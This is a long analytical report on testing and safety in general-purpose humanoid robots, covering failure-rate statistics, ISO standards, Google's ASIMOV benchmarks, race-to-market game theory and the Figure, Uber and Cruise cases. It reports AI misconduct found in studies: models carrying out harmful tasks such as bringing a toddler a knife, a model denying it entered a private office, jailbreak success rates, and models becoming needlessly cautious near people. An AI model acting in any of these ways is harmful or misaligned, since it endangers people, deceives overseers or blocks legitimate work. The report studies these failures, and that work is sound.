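A developer who wants to prove a failure rate also has to build a robot that fails considerably less often than that. A robot that fails once in 10,000 picks on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance. If a single failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs around 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

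Testing for failures that could injure someone requires much larger samples. To bound the rate of such failures at one in a million, robots must complete 3 million picks without such a failure, which takes 25,000 hours of operation. To finish in the 103 days between Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5, Google would have needed about 22 robots working two shifts every working day.

NVIDIA's toy-assembly test was far smaller. With a reasoning model checking the work, GR00T 2 assembled each of three toys 97 or 98 times out of 100. For a toy with two failures in 100 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. At the reported rate, a factory making 500 of these toys a day might expect ten failures a day, but the test can't rule out 30. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 3%.

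The test was big enough to show that checking and retrying helps, because a gain of at least 13 successes over GR00T 2 alone is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is weak evidence about how the robot would do in a factory. 易玉琴 similarly writes that GR00T 2 has not yet been shown to run stably for long periods in complex industrial settings.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the job. Thirty thousand picks of one bracket under one lamp are good evidence of how reliably the robot will repeat that task, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle an oily bracket from a new supplier. Testers can list the conditions that vary in the plant and run a good number of attempts under each, but this multiplies the work.

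Retraining a robot's model to fix one failure may introduce another, so failure-free trials of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. AI is also making new versions faster to produce. Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon can watch video of a failed task, suggest a cause, and test a fix in simulation and on real robots, according to 凤凰网. This should raise success rates quickly, but a developer that retrains its model every week can never complete a month of testing on one version. A plant could reasonably insist on a frozen version and accept updates only after they pass the same tests.

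### What a long record looks like

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, has published its own analyses of well over 100 million driverless miles, which show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. No developer of general-purpose robots could attempt the same comparison today, because none has nearly enough hours of work.

Even 100 million miles is too few to compare Waymo's death rate reliably with that of human drivers. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would cause about one death over that distance. With so few deaths, a difference between Waymo and human drivers could easily be luck.

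A good average also didn't prevent strange failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some of its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

A fleet can have these failures and still have a low crash rate, because encounters with stopped school buses are a very small part of all the driving it does. When a human driver misreads a stopped school bus, the error affects one car, but a software fault may cause the same error in every car that runs the software. A thousand humanoids running the same VLA would also share its weaknesses.

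A plant could limit the damage by using its robots only for the brackets they have a long record of handling.

An equivalent record for a general-purpose robot would need to contain:

- hours worked and tasks attempted, for each site, type of task and software version
- every failure, with its cost and whether the robot noticed it
- every intervention, including help from teleoperators, who may be in another country and out of the customer's sight
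- injuries, near misses and emergency stops
- error rates and speeds for people doing the same job at the same site

A robot can look completely autonomous to a visitor on the factory floor even if a teleoperator has to intervene every ten minutes.

No developer appears to publish a record like this. Figure has probably come closest. It published the running hours and the number of parts loaded from its work at a BMW plant in 2025, but not a full list of failures and interventions. Google DeepMind has given one percentage from two car plants. Developers publish so little partly because nobody requires more. American regulators require companies with driverless cars to report crashes, which lets outsiders check some of Waymo's claims, but robot makers don't have to publish how often their robots drop things. A customer can still ask for the figures before signing a contract, and a large one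 such as Mercedes-Benz is in a good position to get them.

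## What makes a robot safe and how developers test it

A reliable robot can still be unsafe. People use the word "safe" for at least four different properties of a robot, and a developer has to test each one differently.

### Four kinds of safety

A robot can meet every limit on force and speed and still harm someone. Suppose a robot in a care home has a light, padded arm that moves slowly and stops as soon as it touches anything. If it gives a resident the pills meant for the man next door, it may poison her.

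| Kind of safety | What the developer has to show | How the pill robot could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on force and speed | Contact with the robot does not injure people | The arm swings into the resident's face |
| Functional safety | The machine reaches a safe state when a part or its software fails | A joint sensor breaks and the arm keeps moving |
| Semantic safety | The robot recognises actions that are dangerous because of what they mean in the situation | It hands over someone else's pills |
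| Resistance to malicious instructions | People can't get the robot to do harm on purpose | A visitor gets it to hand over the whole medicine box |

Limits on force and speed are the easiest to test, because an engineer can make the arm hit a gauge. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives limits for 29 areas of the body, based on where pressure starts to hurt. For a brief knock on the chest, the limit is 280 newtons. The specification treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the energy of the knock can be at most

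E = F² ÷ 2k = 280² ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1.6 joules

An arm whose moving parts act like a 4-kilogram weight reaches that energy at about 0.9 metres a second, so it has to stay below that speed near people.

Functional safety is about how often a protective function fails. Under ISO 13849-1, a function at performance level d, a common level for industrial robots, must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers usually achieve this with two separate circuits that check each other and stop the machine if they disagree. Such circuits would stop the arm after the sensor broke, but they can't detect whether it is holding the wrong person's pills.

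Semantic safety is harder to specify. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as covering the countless common-sense constraints of working around people. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". The robot has to work out that this doesn't mean scalding, and nobody could list every request of this kind in advance.

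### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

The emergency stop on a robot arm bolted to the floor cuts the power, springs clamp brakes onto the joints, and the arm freezes. A two-legged robot stays upright by adjusting its joints hundreds of times a second, so cutting its power can make it fall over. Even with brakes on every joint, it can tip over if it freezes in the middle of a step.

If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases

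E = mass × gravity × height = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

This is almost 400 times the limit for a knock on the chest. The comparison overstates the danger somewhat, because the floor would absorb much of the energy and the limit is set where pain begins, not injury. But even a tenth of the energy would be about 40 times the limit. A stiff robot of this size that starts out leaning five degrees hits the floor in about 1.1 seconds, so a person nearby has little time to move.

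One alternative is to lower the robot in a controlled way. Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by moving out of the way, standing still or dropping to its knees. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. This flexibility is useful because a robot that knelt whenever someone walked past would get little done in a busy warehouse.

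If kneeling lowers the centre of mass of the 70-kilogram robot to half a metre, a fall from there releases about 340 joules. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and 1.5 seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 2.7 metres before it is down. A robot 1.75 metres tall can hit someone up to about 1.75 metres away if it falls, so it should start to react when the person is about 4.5 metres away. (These numbers are illustrative.) Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds, and a box of that weight carried at a height of one metre adds about 220 joules to the energy of a fall.

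Kneeling also makes functional safety harder to achieve. A fixed arm needs only its brakes to reach a safe state, whereas a humanoid needs its battery, leg motors, balance sensors and computer to keep working until it has finished kneeling. A fault in any of them before then could make the robot fall.

### What the technical standards cover

Three ISO standards matter most for general-purpose robots. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

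| Standard | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Current editions published in 2025 | Industrial robots, and how companies install and use them |
| ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, under revision in 2025 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants, but not industrial or medical robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Planned, with drafting under way in 2025 | Industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels |

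Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers a humanoid at the bracket bench. ISO 10218 has detailed rules for the danger from its arms, but engineers developed those rules mainly for machines that stay upright without power. ISO 13482 covers robots that help people at home, not in a factory. ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap, but Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that standards for humanoids working without fences are far from ready. He expects such robots to leave their cages within 18 months, so some may start work before the standard for testing them is finished.

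Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most were about physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. Sárosi concluded that research was slow to take up changes in the main safety standards.

Even a finished ISO 25785-1 wouldn't address several hazards of learned control. The model may classify a crouching worker as a box, or output a dangerous action even when every circuit works. Further training may change its behaviour in situations that nobody retests. A company installing a robot has to assess its risks, in principle including all of these, but the standards don't provide a test that shows a neural network will produce the right action in a new situation. A 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, describes methods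 but doesn't set requirements.

A simulated experiment shows a hazard that is easy to miss. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that improves the software and instructions it uses to control a robot. In tests on new tasks, seven attempts were unsafe, all by improved versions. Each time, the back of the gripper's right finger made the first contact. That part sits 12 millimetres below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down, but the agent's tools reported only the tip's position, so the agent could not find out how much clearance it needed.

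The original version made no unsafe attempts, partly because it grasped objects less often. A more capable version can therefore introduce new hazards. An engineer could fix this problem by reporting the gripper's lowest point, but only after someone had discovered the problem.

### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test semantic safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first one, with questions based partly on hospital injury reports. The researchers also gave models a "constitution", a written list of rules to follow. On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the desired answer 87.6% of the time with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and 94.7% with the best constitution listed.

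*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025. The benchmark again drew on real injury reports, this time from about 100 American emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. AI models turned such reports into written scenarios and short videos, and five people labelled each one. A third part of the benchmark contains images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as the maximum weight it can lift. The model being tested has to point to the objects the robot can handle without breaking the rule.

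| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the likeliest injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct on average for three leading models |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenarios | Up to 74% correct |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | The same scenarios | Up to 66% correct |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% of videos |
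| Point only to objects the robot can handle safely | 164 images with rules | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it. They also did worse with video than with text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro mistimed interventions by 0.75 seconds on average, and a robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels about 37 centimetres in that time. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, but a robot often needs a small, fast model on board.

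These scores are more than a year old, and leading models have improved a lot since, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do. Some of the weaknesses also took fairly little extra training to reduce. After Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics reasoning model on just 200 more images with rules, it broke the rules less often than any of the major models they tested.

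The test is probably easier than real life, because Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which the human raters disagreed. This makes the answers more trustworthy but also removes the ambiguous situations where a robot most needs good judgment. Google's models generated the scenarios, images and videos, which could favour Gemini, although people supplied the correct answers.

Google DeepMind has since added tests that are closer to the work robots do. According to Parada, ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether an embodied reasoning model will refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work once the area was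 clear.

The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are malicious instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. 凤凰网 reports that the benchmark contains hundreds of prompts across dozens of types of situation, and that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attempts and ER 2 resisted 82%. However, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on this benchmark. 凤凰网 is probably right, since Google published the figure alongside the benchmark.

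The score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, so it matters for a robot's safety only if the robot is directed by Argon or a model that resists attacks equally well.

The improvement is large, since the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 18% to 0.5%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

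1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can reduce this risk by blocking users after a few refusals.

### Steering movements away from people

Google DeepMind's safety work also covers the robot's movements. The *Gemini Robotics 1.5* report describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before acting to triggering collision avoidance.

A method called guidance adds such protection to a VLA that generates its movements from noise, by changing the direction *f* that the model outputs at each step:

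guided direction = f − w × ∇C

C is a penalty that grows as the planned movement gets closer to a person or obstacle. ∇C points in the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, so subtracting it shifts the movement away from the person or obstacle, and *w* sets how strongly. Suppose the model plans to move the gripper to a point 20 centimetres from a worker's hand, and the penalty applies within 30 centimetres. With C = ½ × (30 − distance)² and *w* = 0.5, one correction moves that point 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 centimetres away from the hand.

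This doesn't require retraining the model, but the arm may still hit the hand if *w* is too small, and the robot may never reach a rack with a worker beside it if *w* is too large. Guidance also works only for people and obstacles the robot has detected. It therefore makes collisions less likely but can't replace a separate, tested limit on the arm's speed and force.

### What happens when a model has to act

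A benchmark of text and images can show whether a model can identify dangers. This matters because a model that can't identify the danger of giving a toddler a knife is unlikely to act safely. Such benchmarks are also cheap, put nobody at risk and let developers test each new version on the same questions. But several experiments from late 2026 suggest that models often fail to apply this ability when they control a robot.

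*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested a model with a cheap robot arm on three hazards, involving vitamins, a cat and a knife. The model attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. The other 11 attempts failed because of clumsiness, so a better arm would probably have done more harm. The model named the harm every time in separate safety checks, but mentioned it in only 3 of the 464 commands it sent while acting. In one trial it noted that no cats should be near a plate of chocolate, but did not check for any. With only 15 trials, the true refusal rate could be as high as 20%.

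Larger tests had similar results. RoboHarm is a set of five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that three models controlling real arms explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials. One model produced 20 of those refusals on a single task. If each model tried each task 20 times, that model refused the task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) extended the comparison to seven models, in text, in simulation and on a real robot, and concluded that refusals in text do not carry over to robot control.

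*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe when they answered questions about the scenarios in text. When controlling a simulated robot in the same scenarios, however, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates don't estimate how often robots would do such things in a real home.

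These experiments suggest at least two causes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that models often failed to understand their surroundings, which better perception could fix. But the model with the cheap arm identified the hazardous object in its first message in every trial and still carried on. Better perception wouldn't have helped there, but a separate check before each action might have, because the model recognised the harm when asked directly.

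*LEASH* (2026) proposes a safety layer of this kind, consisting of a planner and three gates, that can work with almost any robot a general model controls. Its tests also found the opposite problem: some models became too cautious when people were present. This affects safety as well as convenience, because owners may switch off a protection that keeps stopping the robot needlessly.

Adding layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Google DeepMind compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each independently miss one hazard in ten, one hazard in 1,000 gets through all three. But a dirty camera lens could weaken every layer that relies on the camera. The planner and gates in *LEASH* share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from that policy could get past all of them.

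Text and images also can't show how hard an arm hits someone, how long a humanoid takes to kneel or whether its brakes work. Developers have to measure these on the actual robot, with its normal load and the software version that customers will use.

### What the companies publish about safety

Google DeepMind publishes the most about semantic safety, including its benchmarks and a separate safety report for Gemini Robotics 2. In the model card for its reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare, transport and other work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read literally, this rule excludes most jobs that a strong humanoid could do near people, though partners such as Mercedes-Benz may have separate terms.

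NVIDIA concentrates more on functional safety, which makes sense for a chip maker. In 2025, it extended Halos, its safety programme for driverless cars, to robots. The programme includes a laboratory that inspects how customers combine NVIDIA's products with their own. NVIDIA also sells a version of its Thor robot computer with safety features for industrial use, and Digit 5 uses this version to detect people. In the model cards for its open GR00T models, NVIDIA treats safety as a responsibility shared with developers, who have to test the models for their own use.

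Hugging Face publishes tools more than test results. Its LeRobot library has a setting that limits how far a joint's target can move in one step, so that a bad output from the model can't make the arm jump across the table. The user has to choose the limit. Hugging Face also developed a file format for model weights that can't run hidden code when someone opens the file. This protects the user's computer but doesn't prevent errors in the robot's behavior, such as handing someone the wrong pills.

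The robot makers say more about the body. Agility has published how Digit 5 responds to people, while 1X relies heavily on making its home robot, NEO, light and soft. NEO weighs about 30 kilograms, so a fall with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres would release about 265 joules, less than half as much as the 70-kilogram robot's fall. Unitree asks people to keep a safe distance from its G1 humanoid, which is sensible in a laboratory but not much use to someone who wants a robot to work beside them.

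These companies are hard to compare because they publish evidence about different kinds of safety. For example, a light robot may fail to recognise a dangerous request, and a humanoid that scores well on ASIMOV may not kneel in time. None of the companies appears to publish how often its robots fail to detect an approaching person during normal work. Agility could publish that figure for Digit 5, along with how far the robot is from the person when it finishes kneeling.

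## Whether competition makes developers less careful

A developer could measure how often its robots fail to notice an approaching person, but this would take months, and a rival that skipped the work could reach customers first. Many people who study AI fear that this pressure makes every developer less careful. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Being early brings a large advantage.
2. Safety work costs time.
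3. A developer does not bear all the harm its robots cause.
4. No developer can rely on its rivals to wait.
5. So each developer tests less than all of them would prefer.

The conclusion follows from the premises fairly well, as a simple game shows. It is less clear that the premises are true of robotics.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each have a new robot and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for six months first. The market is worth 100 points of profit. If both release at the same time, each gets 50. If one releases first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. A company that releases an untested robot also pays L, the extra compensation it can expect to owe for injuries and damage.

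| | B tests | B releases untested |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 70 − L |
| A releases untested | A gets 70 − L, B gets 30 | A gets 50 − L, B gets 50 − L |

If B tests, A gets 70 − L by releasing and 50 by testing. If B releases, A gets 50 − L by releasing and 30 by testing. Either way, A gets 20 − L more by releasing, so A should release if L is below 20. The same is true for B. If L is 10, both release and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

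Other people may lose much more than the companies do. If each untested release causes 30 points of harm and the company bears only 10 of them, the two companies lose 20 points between them and everyone else loses 40.

Stricter liability can change the result. If courts made each company pay for all 30 points of harm, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a serious accident costs 1,000 points and testing cuts its probability from 3% to 0.5%. L is 2.5% of 1,000, or 25, which is enough to make a rich company test. A start-up with 300 points of assets would go bankrupt and lose only those 300, so its L is 7.5 and it releases the robot untested. Compulsory insurance would solve this if the insurer charged 25 points more for an untested robot. If the insurer can't tell which robots are tested, it will charge the same for all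 of them, and the start-up will have no financial reason to test.

Customers can also punish a careless company. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a developer that ignores safety may be found out and sell nothing. Let p be the probability of this, and keep L at 10. Against a careful rival, releasing now brings 70 × (1 − p) − 10, which is less than 50 once p is above about 14%. Against a careless rival, it brings 50 × (1 − p) − 10, which is less than 30 only once p is above 20%. Between 14% and 20%, each company does best by copying the other. Two careful companies will stay careful and two careless ones will stay careless, so a lot depends on what each expects of its rival. (This assumes that the lost sales don't go to the rival.)

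The simplest case is a smaller first-mover advantage, which reduces the incentive to skip testing. If the first company got 55 points and the second 45, releasing an untested robot would be the better choice only if L were below 5.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known general form of the argument. It models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity e measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

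Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also takes an extra risk in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

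With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the teams choose a safety level of one half and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the probability of disaster is 80%. If the two teams had an enmity of one half instead, they would choose full safety.

Robotics differs from this model in three ways. Many companies can sell robots at once, so second place is worth something. Robots are also more likely to cause many separate injuries than one disaster that ends the race, which gives companies, insurers and regulators a chance to learn from early accidents. However, every careless robot maker can injure people, not just the winner as in the model.

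Enmity is probably lower in robotics too, since some competitors share investors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first is not worth much or if the disaster would damage the wider economy. A single robot injury wouldn't damage the wider economy, but a serious one could put customers off every company's humanoids.

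Models differ on whether companies should know how far ahead their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their capabilities. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and have no agreement to keep, while firms that choose repeatedly can hold back together only if each can see what the other is doing. Robot makers are more like the firms that choose repeatedly.

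### How well the premises hold up

The history of robot vacuum cleaners gives good reason to doubt that entering a market early brings a lasting advantage. Electrolux sold one of the first, the Trilobite, in 2001. The Roomba followed a year later at a much lower price and took over the market. Its maker, iRobot, led for well over a decade, then lost ground to Chinese rivals and filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Entering early may help more with general-purpose robots, because robots at work produce training data and customers dislike switching. Nobody has yet shown that either effect is large enough to decide the market.

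Safety work takes time, but less than those who make this argument suggest. The trials that reveal dangerous movements also reveal faults such as dropped brackets, which the developer has to fix before a factory will buy the robot. Finding rare failures in messy places takes longer. Koetsier reports that Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares data for AI developers, says driverless-car companies spent billions and more than a decade on systems for learning from every failure, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind. iMerit sells help with this work, so his estimate may be high. But even if the gap is half that, a six-month delay would barely narrow it, and a company may be tempted not to delay at all.

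Companies do bear some of the harm they cause. A start-up whose robot kills someone could lose its customers and investors as well as a lawsuit, which makes L much bigger than the compensation alone. But some of the harm falls on competitors. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, NVIDIA and Toyota suspended their tests on public roads, and Uber didn't have to pay them for the delay.

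This premise also matters less than it seems, because a company in the game releases an untested robot whenever L is below 20, even if it pays for all the harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) likewise studies a race in which a developer that ignores safety saves money and moves faster, but is the only one at risk.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simplified AI development race. In each round, two players each chose between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's chance of a personal setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players often chose Unsafe even when the maximum was 90%.

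The experiment is also the best direct evidence that rivals can't rely on one another. Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but that result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

These findings come from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The experiment also had no comparison group of players without rivals. It therefore suggests that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but not that having a competitor makes people careless.

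The best objection to the fourth premise is that companies release more than one robot. Suppose both companies agree to test, and that if either cheats, neither tests again. With L at 10, a company that cheats gets 60 points for that release and 40 for each later one, instead of 50 for every release. A company does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values each release at least half as much as the one before. A start-up that may run out of money within a year probably values later releases less than that.

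Rivals would also have to know whether a company had cheated, and they can see its release date but not its test records. A private agreement to delay products might also break competition law. A shared technical standard avoids most of these problems, because companies can usually write one together legally and an outside body can check who meets it. Six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, agreed on a limit in 2022 when they pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. But this pledge probably cost them few sales, so it is weak evidence that they would agree to delay products.

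### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He accuses it of dismissing his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, and DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's summary, give the main allegations:

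- In impact tests, the Figure 02 humanoid produced more than 20 times the force that causes pain, and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull.
- A malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep and narrowly missing an employee.
- Figure had no formal system for recording accidents and near misses.
- It stopped certifying an emergency stop, and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.
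- Executives showed investors a detailed safety plan and cut it back after the funding round closed.

Gruendel described the plan as "gutted" (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed written warnings and five weeks after a review that praised his work. He says the company cited a change in business direction.

Figure's spokesperson gave a different reason, "poor performance", and called the allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court. None of the claims had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

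The timing of Gruendel's dismissal supports his retaliation claim. According to DDG, California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025, but this is weak evidence against him because the post was mainly about the robot's battery and employees have obvious reasons to praise their employer.

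Many industrial robot arms are strong enough to fracture a skull, which is why factories put fences around them. The more serious allegation is that employees stood close to Figure's robots without barriers or reliable emergency stops while the company was planning to sell to homes.

Even if every allegation is true, it is unclear how much competition contributed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the effect of competition from impatience for profit and from harm that falls on others. A company with no rivals can still have the last two reasons to hurry. Suppose its investors want revenue, so it would lose 5 points by waiting six months. If L is 4, it releases an untested robot even without rivals.

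Kalil's account of the complaint emphasizes that executives allegedly wanted to impress investors. Figure had to compete with other start-ups for investors' money, so rivalry may have played a part, but the complaint is better evidence that haste erodes safety than that competition does. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, has encouraged haste. "We care about turbo velocity," he said in 2025, according to OODA Loop. Modern Robotics reports that he now says Figure will sell robots to consumers only after it has proved them safe and reliable.

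### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Companies developing driverless cars were in a similar race a few years earlier. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive until 2017, treated the technology as essential to Uber's survival, and the company was far behind Waymo. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber's test cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but those differences can't explain most of a more than 400-fold gap.

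On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. A few months earlier it had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, and the lone operator was distracted by her phone. The NTSB listed the operator's inattention first among the causes but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020.

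Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was much closer to Waymo. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and Cruise was expanding quickly into other cities. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying in part that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

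Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but did not open them to everyone in San Francisco until 2024. It is still in business, and by its own analysis it has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

Uber fits the argument well because it was behind and cut back on supervision, although saving money could also explain the smaller crews. Cruise fits less well, because a human driver caused the first collision and concealing information from regulators damaged the company as much as the crash did. Waymo's record is evidence against the first premise, since moving slowly did it little harm in the end. But Waymo could take 15 years because its parent company was rich, and a start-up with 18 months of money left can't.

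These cases also show that L can be enormous, but Uber and Cruise learned this only after people had been hurt. California regulators could stop Cruise within weeks because a driverless car needs a permit to carry passengers there. A company that puts a humanoid in a warehouse generally needs no such permit, so a robot maker has less to fear from a regulator.

### Does competition ever make developers more careful?

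Some developers take more care than the argument predicts, partly because of competition and partly despite it. Google DeepMind lets only partners and selected testers use its vision-language-action models, several companies publish safety tests, and Mercedes-Benz has run trials with Apptronik for more than two and a half years without moving to regular use.

Google DeepMind's restrictions mostly exist despite competition, since they leave it with fewer users and less training data. But restricting access also stops rivals from studying the model. To the extent that Google restricts access for this reason, competition causes the restriction without making Google more concerned about safety.

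Competition more easily explains why companies publish safety tests. A company that scores well on a benchmark can use the result to win customers, and one that designs the benchmark can choose what it measures. Agility's Digit 5, which kneels or steps aside when people approach, is a clearer example because Agility is selling safety as a feature. Rachman and colleagues go further and argue that robots will not be used in care homes unless they are safe.

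Customers would be cautious even without competition, but competition makes their caution more effective. A car maker that rejects one company's humanoid can try another's, so each supplier has a reason to satisfy the car maker's safety engineers. With only one supplier, the car maker would have to accept that supplier's robot or do without.

Competition improves safety only if buyers can judge how safe a robot is and would suffer if it were unsafe. A car maker can run trials for months and is responsible for injuries to its own workers. A family choosing a home robot will mostly see videos, and Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration shows nothing about the rare situations that decide whether a robot is safe. People who pass a delivery robot in the street have no say in the purchase. So competition is more likely to improve safety in factories and to reduce it in homes and public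 places, unless someone independent tests the robots and publishes the results.

Researchers could check whether competition makes developers less careful by comparing how long developers test robots before release in markets with many competitors and in markets with few. Robot makers would first have to publish their testing hours.

### Injuries, videos and missing hours

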